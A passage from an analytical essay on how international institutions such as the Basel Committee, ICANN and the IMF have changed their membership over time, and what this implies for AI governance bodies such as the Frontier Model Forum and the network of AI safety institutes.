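| AI standards committees | ISO and IEC, 2017; CEN and CENELEC, 2021 | Inclusiveness group in the European committee, 2023 | 1.5 | Unknown | National bodies hold the votes | General-purpose models went to an EU code |
| Partnership on AI | 5 companies, 2016 | Half the board to outsiders, 2017 | 0.3 | Unknown | Companies fund and co-govern it | Weapons risks went to the Forum |
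| Frontier Model Forum | 4 companies, 2023 | 2 more companies, 2024 | 0.8 | Unknown | Only frontier developers can join | Unclear |
| Standards Authority | 3 companies, planned | None | – | – | Not yet written | – |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU, 2024 | None | 2 so far | – | No formal admission procedure | Unclear; 8 of 10 members signed other texts |
| NASD | Investment firms, 1939 | Half the board to outsiders, 1996 | 57 | $100 million | Industry regulates itself under the SEC | None known |

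The Basel Committee's 34-year gap overstates how long correction took, because the complaints in its files date only from 1991. The AI bodies' short gaps are weak evidence of quick correction, since a body founded in 2023 has not existed long enough to have a long one. Some of the quickest changes were also small, such as the IPCC setting up a committee and the Forum admitting two companies much like its founders.

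The cost of correction is known for only two bodies, ICANN and the NASD, and neither spent the money mainly on new seats. ICANN spent it largely on lawyers, and the NASD on policing the market. Adding a seat seems to cost the body little, but the new member can need a lot of time and money for specialists and travel to use it. Nobody has totaled those costs.

### Four explanations for delay

Founders' power to veto changes explains only some of the cases. It fits ICANN well, where the US government refused to share control in 2005 and then set the terms on which it left. It does little to explain ISO, where no founder has a veto and developing countries make up most of the membership but still play a small part in the committees. Reformers need the agreement of founders who hold a veto, but those founders may give it. The Partnership's founders could have blocked any change, yet they gave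 up half the board in four months.

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares institutions with firms. Just as a firm with competitors has to please its customers, an institution whose members can get what they need elsewhere has to share influence with them or lose them. But some tasks favour a single institution, and its members stay even when they are unhappy, so the founders' privileges can last for decades.

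Lipscy (2015) compares the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, using the features they share to isolate the effect of policy area on how quickly an institution changes. In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, asked both for more votes, more staff posts and more respect for its ideas about development, and threatened to hold back money. It got its way much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy's explanation is that many different donors can give development aid, while rescuing a country from a financial crisis takes a lender with global reach and a lot of cash at short notice.

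ICANN fits this theory, since nobody gains from a second root zone that most computers don't use. Basel fits less well because, as Walter points out, its standards leave countries plenty of discretion. Countries therefore have less reason to stay with them than with a single technical standard, and a rival should have been feasible. The theory predicts that the committee would either admit new members early or lose influence. It did neither before 2009, and the proposed Asian alternative did not succeed.

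A credible threat to leave can also fail. In 1984 the United States demanded that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, give its main funders more say, and withdrew when UNESCO refused. An American official had predicted that the threat would speed up reform, but serious reform did not come until 1999. The United States did not rejoin for nearly twenty years.

The theory is also about members, and people outside a body cannot threaten to leave it. Even among members, the threat's force depends on how much the body would lose if the member left. Access Now's resignation barely affected the Partnership, whereas Google could badly damage the planned Standards Authority by leaving it.

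A third explanation is that outsiders have already adopted the early rules. India, for example, adopted the first Basel accord in 1992 and the second from 2007, and got its seat in 2009. This made enlargement easy, because the newcomers were not asking to reopen the rules, but it also made the old rules harder to change. The explanation does not fully fit the European AI standards. SC 42 had a finished management standard, yet Europe wrote its own, which caused a long delay.

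Shocks are the last possible factor. The 2008 financial crisis led the Basel Committee to admit new members within seven months, but the Asian crisis of 1997, which hit countries outside the committee, did not. The NASD's board changed after a scandal among its most powerful members. Shocks therefore seem to prompt change when they embarrass a body's founders, although three episodes are thin evidence. The IPCC and the Partnership changed without a shock, but they did so early, when there was little to undo.

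### New seats and new decisions

Changes in who sits at the table and changes in what a body produces often come apart.

| | Output changed | Output changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Seats changed | ISO 26000, with its six groups | ICANN's user elections; the Forum's two new companies |
| Seats did not change | Basel II dropping the OECD test; the network dropping "safety" | SC 42 keeping its inherited definition of risk |

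Basel's enlargement is hard to classify because the rules changed soon afterwards, but mainly in response to the crisis. Where output changed but seats did not, people who already had power pushed for the change. In the Basel case they were supervisors and bankers in rich countries, and in the network's case it was the new American government.

The clearest case of poorer countries changing a text is the IPCC's dispute over the value of a life, in which their governments withheld consent from the summary. A newcomer probably gains more from the right to refuse a final text than from a place on the team that drafts it. The emerging economies' best-documented successes at Basel were also refusals. But a right to refuse doesn't let a newcomer put a new subject on the agenda, which is what critics of the Forum want.

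### Is it better to start small?

Writers on international institutions disagree about whether starting with few members is a wise way to build a strong institution or a way for powerful states to trap the rest. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom observe that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. They argue that this can be rational, because letting the most committed states go first and admit others later can produce deeper cooperation than having everybody join at the start.

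An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Seven states prefer these levels of strictness on a scale from 0 to 10: 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 2. They begin with no rule, move one step at a time, and need a two-thirds majority for each step.

If all seven states found the body together, each step needs five votes. Six are willing to go up to 3, but only four want to reach 4, so the rule stops at 3.

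Now suppose the three strictest states start alone. They need only two votes for each step, and they reach a standard of 8. They then admit the others one at a time, strictest first. The standard stays at 8 until the sixth member joins, when four of the six vote to lower it to 7. The seventh member makes no difference, because going lower takes five votes and only four states want it. The same seven states, voting under the same rule, now have a standard of 7 instead of 3. Here a blocking minority protects a strict rule after outsiders have joined, whereas in the invented vote at the start it kept them away.

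The state that wanted 2 now has to accept 7, and *Ruling the World*, by the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, offers a reason it might have joined anyway. Gruber argues that a voluntary arrangement can leave some members worse off than they were before it existed. Suppose the state valued its situation at 5 before its neighbours formed a body. Now staying out is worth 2 and joining is worth 3. The state freely joins, but it is still 2 worse off than before. Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power" because they would still benefit if the losers stayed out.

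Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* suggests that many developing countries joined trade agreements for fear of being left behind while their neighbours went ahead. According to Gruber's *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), the architects of Europe's monetary regime could go further and remove the old status quo as an option. Richard Rosecrance's review, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join but disputes Gruber's explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

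Both arguments can be true of the same body because they address different questions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom ask how strict the rules end up, while Gruber asks whether each member would have been better off if nobody had started it. A body can therefore have strict rules that some members regret.

Basel provides evidence for both sides. Walter cites research by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors concluding that the United States used the 1988 accord to extract gains from Japan by threatening to shut Japanese banks out of New York and London. This is close to go-it-alone power, although Japan was a founding member, not a latecomer. But finance officials from vulnerable emerging economies told Walter they doubted that markets paid much attention to their countries' progress on Basel rules. If they were right, staying out hurt these countries less than Gruber's argument requires.

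### Do AI companies and states fit either argument?

Starting small deepens cooperation only if the founders are the parties most willing to accept limits. The Forum and the planned Standards Authority choose members mainly by how capable their models are, not by that willingness. A leading company might want strict tests because it can afford them, or loose ones because it has the most to release. The most capable companies might therefore be more willing than others to accept limits in some years and less willing in others.

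The founders also have to stay committed. The United States helped assemble the network of safety institutes around the risks of advanced AI, then elected a government with other priorities, and the network had no strict rule for a blocking minority to defend. The seven-state example worked because the founders had reached 8 before anyone else joined. A body that produces only voluntary guidance has nothing comparable to protect, so a narrow founding brings it resentment and little depth.

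Gruber's argument applies only if the founders do well without the latecomers and can make staying out worse for them. Three companies could make staying out worse if governments or large customers began to ask for audits by firms the Standards Authority had approved, which has not happened yet. A small developer would then have to pay for an audit under rules it had no part in writing.

The first condition is harder to meet for the most serious dangers. If six companies hold back a model that could help make a biological weapon and a seventh releases one, the six have not prevented the harm. The Basel founders, by contrast, could make their own banks safer without anyone's help. A seventh developer therefore has some bargaining power that Thailand or Algeria lacked in 1990, and the founders have a reason to admit it early. Countries and trade unions that build no such models do not gain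 this bargaining power.

Smaller states resemble Gruber's latecomers much more than China does, because they will probably use AI systems that other countries have built and tested, while China can go ahead by itself. According to a Carnegie Council review of the political scientist Daniel Drezner's work, disagreement between great powers produces either competing standards in their separate spheres or vague "sham standards" that satisfy political audiences and regulate nothing. A Shanghai organisation alongside a network without China looks more like competing standards than like latecomers seeking to join the same institution.

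### Early advice on building AI institutions

Before most of the AI bodies in the table existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared one central AI organisation with several smaller ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* A central body would have more authority, and poorer participants could follow one set of meetings instead of many. But it would be slow to set up and might be hard to repair. They wrote that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective organisation that survives can block a better one.

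The evidence comes from older treaties. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. It had between six and seven times as many parties and took more than eleven times as long, but it also covered far more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. The Paris climate agreement shows the same trade-off. Its drafters kept legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

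Early designs can also spread from one field to another. Cihon and colleagues traced the Kyoto Protocol's targets and timetables through the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to an older treaty on air pollution. They recommended watching whether the existing AI bodies began to coordinate or conflict before anyone built a central one. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and it has.

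Stix more directly advised settling the procedure for admitting members while setting an institution up. Leaving it until later turns each admission into a political event, and a refusal can look like a provocation. Stix also anticipated Gruber's problem in AI, warning that a prominent new institution might push countries to join against their own interests because the alternative was to be a complete outsider. In a sudden crisis, governments often use existing institutions because that is quicker than building new ones, so a small, half-finished body could gain real power before anyone has reconsidered its membership.

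Neither work could test its advice on AI institutions already in operation. The network's first two years support Stix on one point, because it still has no published way to apply. They also suggest that the fear of lock-in needs some qualification, since the network changed its purpose in a single meeting.

### Provisions that could make later changes cheaper

Founders may have selfish reasons to write flexibility into their rules. Gruber (2003), an earlier version of the 2004 chapter, noted that powerful founders often leave terms open to revision. The European Monetary System, for example, let members realign their exchange rates periodically. Those who lose under the rules have less reason to attack the whole arrangement if they can soften its terms, and they may one day include the founders' own successors in government. But vague terms also let a strong member shed obligations.

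Cihon and colleagues list expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and expansion in modules among the ways to keep an institution adaptable. An expiry date helps because the arrangement then ends unless someone renews it. The target date for ending US oversight of ICANN was 2000, but the US government could keep renewing its role, and the contract ended only when the government let it lapse. A deadline is effective only if the party that benefits from delay cannot extend it alone. Expiry also gives anyone who wants to end the institution a chance to do so by blocking renewal, which matters for a safety body with powerful opponents.

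The International Monetary Fund's rules have long required a review of members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, at least every five years. Yet Lipscy found that Germany, Italy and Japan still had smaller shares of the vote than their economies would justify more than half a century after the Second World War. A change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, and the United States, a founding member, holds more than 15 percent, so it can block any change a review proposes.

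A formula can correct voting power better than a review. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, used mechanical voting rules in its later years, so votes shifted with members' weight without anyone having to make concessions in a negotiation. An AI body could also tie votes to something measurable. But such formulas follow power, so they would help a rising developer or state and not a poor one.

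Tiers of membership are useful if members can move up from the lower tier. Any full member of ISO can choose to move from observing a committee to participating in it, although many poorer members cannot afford the work. Observers on the Basel Committee have no such right. Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were observers in 2019, and the committee still had 28 members in 2026. The three tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed for the network of institutes would need a published test and a guarantee that any country passing it moves up.

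Reserved seats gave outsiders half of the Partnership's board. Such seats offer little security if the rest of the board can abolish them, as ICANN's board did when it changed the bylaws to remove the users' elected seats. The League of Nations had a different problem in 1926, when it planned a permanent Council seat for Germany. It offered Brazil and Spain "semi-permanent" seats that depended on repeated election, and both refused. Spain later changed its mind, but Brazil left the League permanently.

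Reserved seats can also preserve the advantage that reformers want to end. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have held their seats since 1945. In 2010, Japan and Germany, which have no permanent seats, together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China and Russia, which do, together paid 4.8 percent. Seats for civil society or poorer countries on an AI board would be safer with fixed terms and a rule that the companies cannot change by themselves.

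Paying people to take part has worked best at the IPCC, but it doesn't help people whom governments never nominate, and ISO still reports gaps in participation after decades of support. The money is also easy to withdraw, as happened to the network of institutes when the United States closed its aid agency. An endowment or a fixed share of member companies' fees would be harder to cut off.

Of the provisions here, only outside supervision can impose a correction on unwilling founders. The SEC did so to the NASD in 1996, and the European Commission did something similar when it rejected SC 42's management standard. But a supervisor can be slow, as the SEC was over the brokers' pricing, and the choice of supervisor can itself become a grievance, as American oversight of ICANN did. Making a Standards Authority answer to the SEC would make it easier for the United States to correct, but not for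 countries such as Kenya or India.
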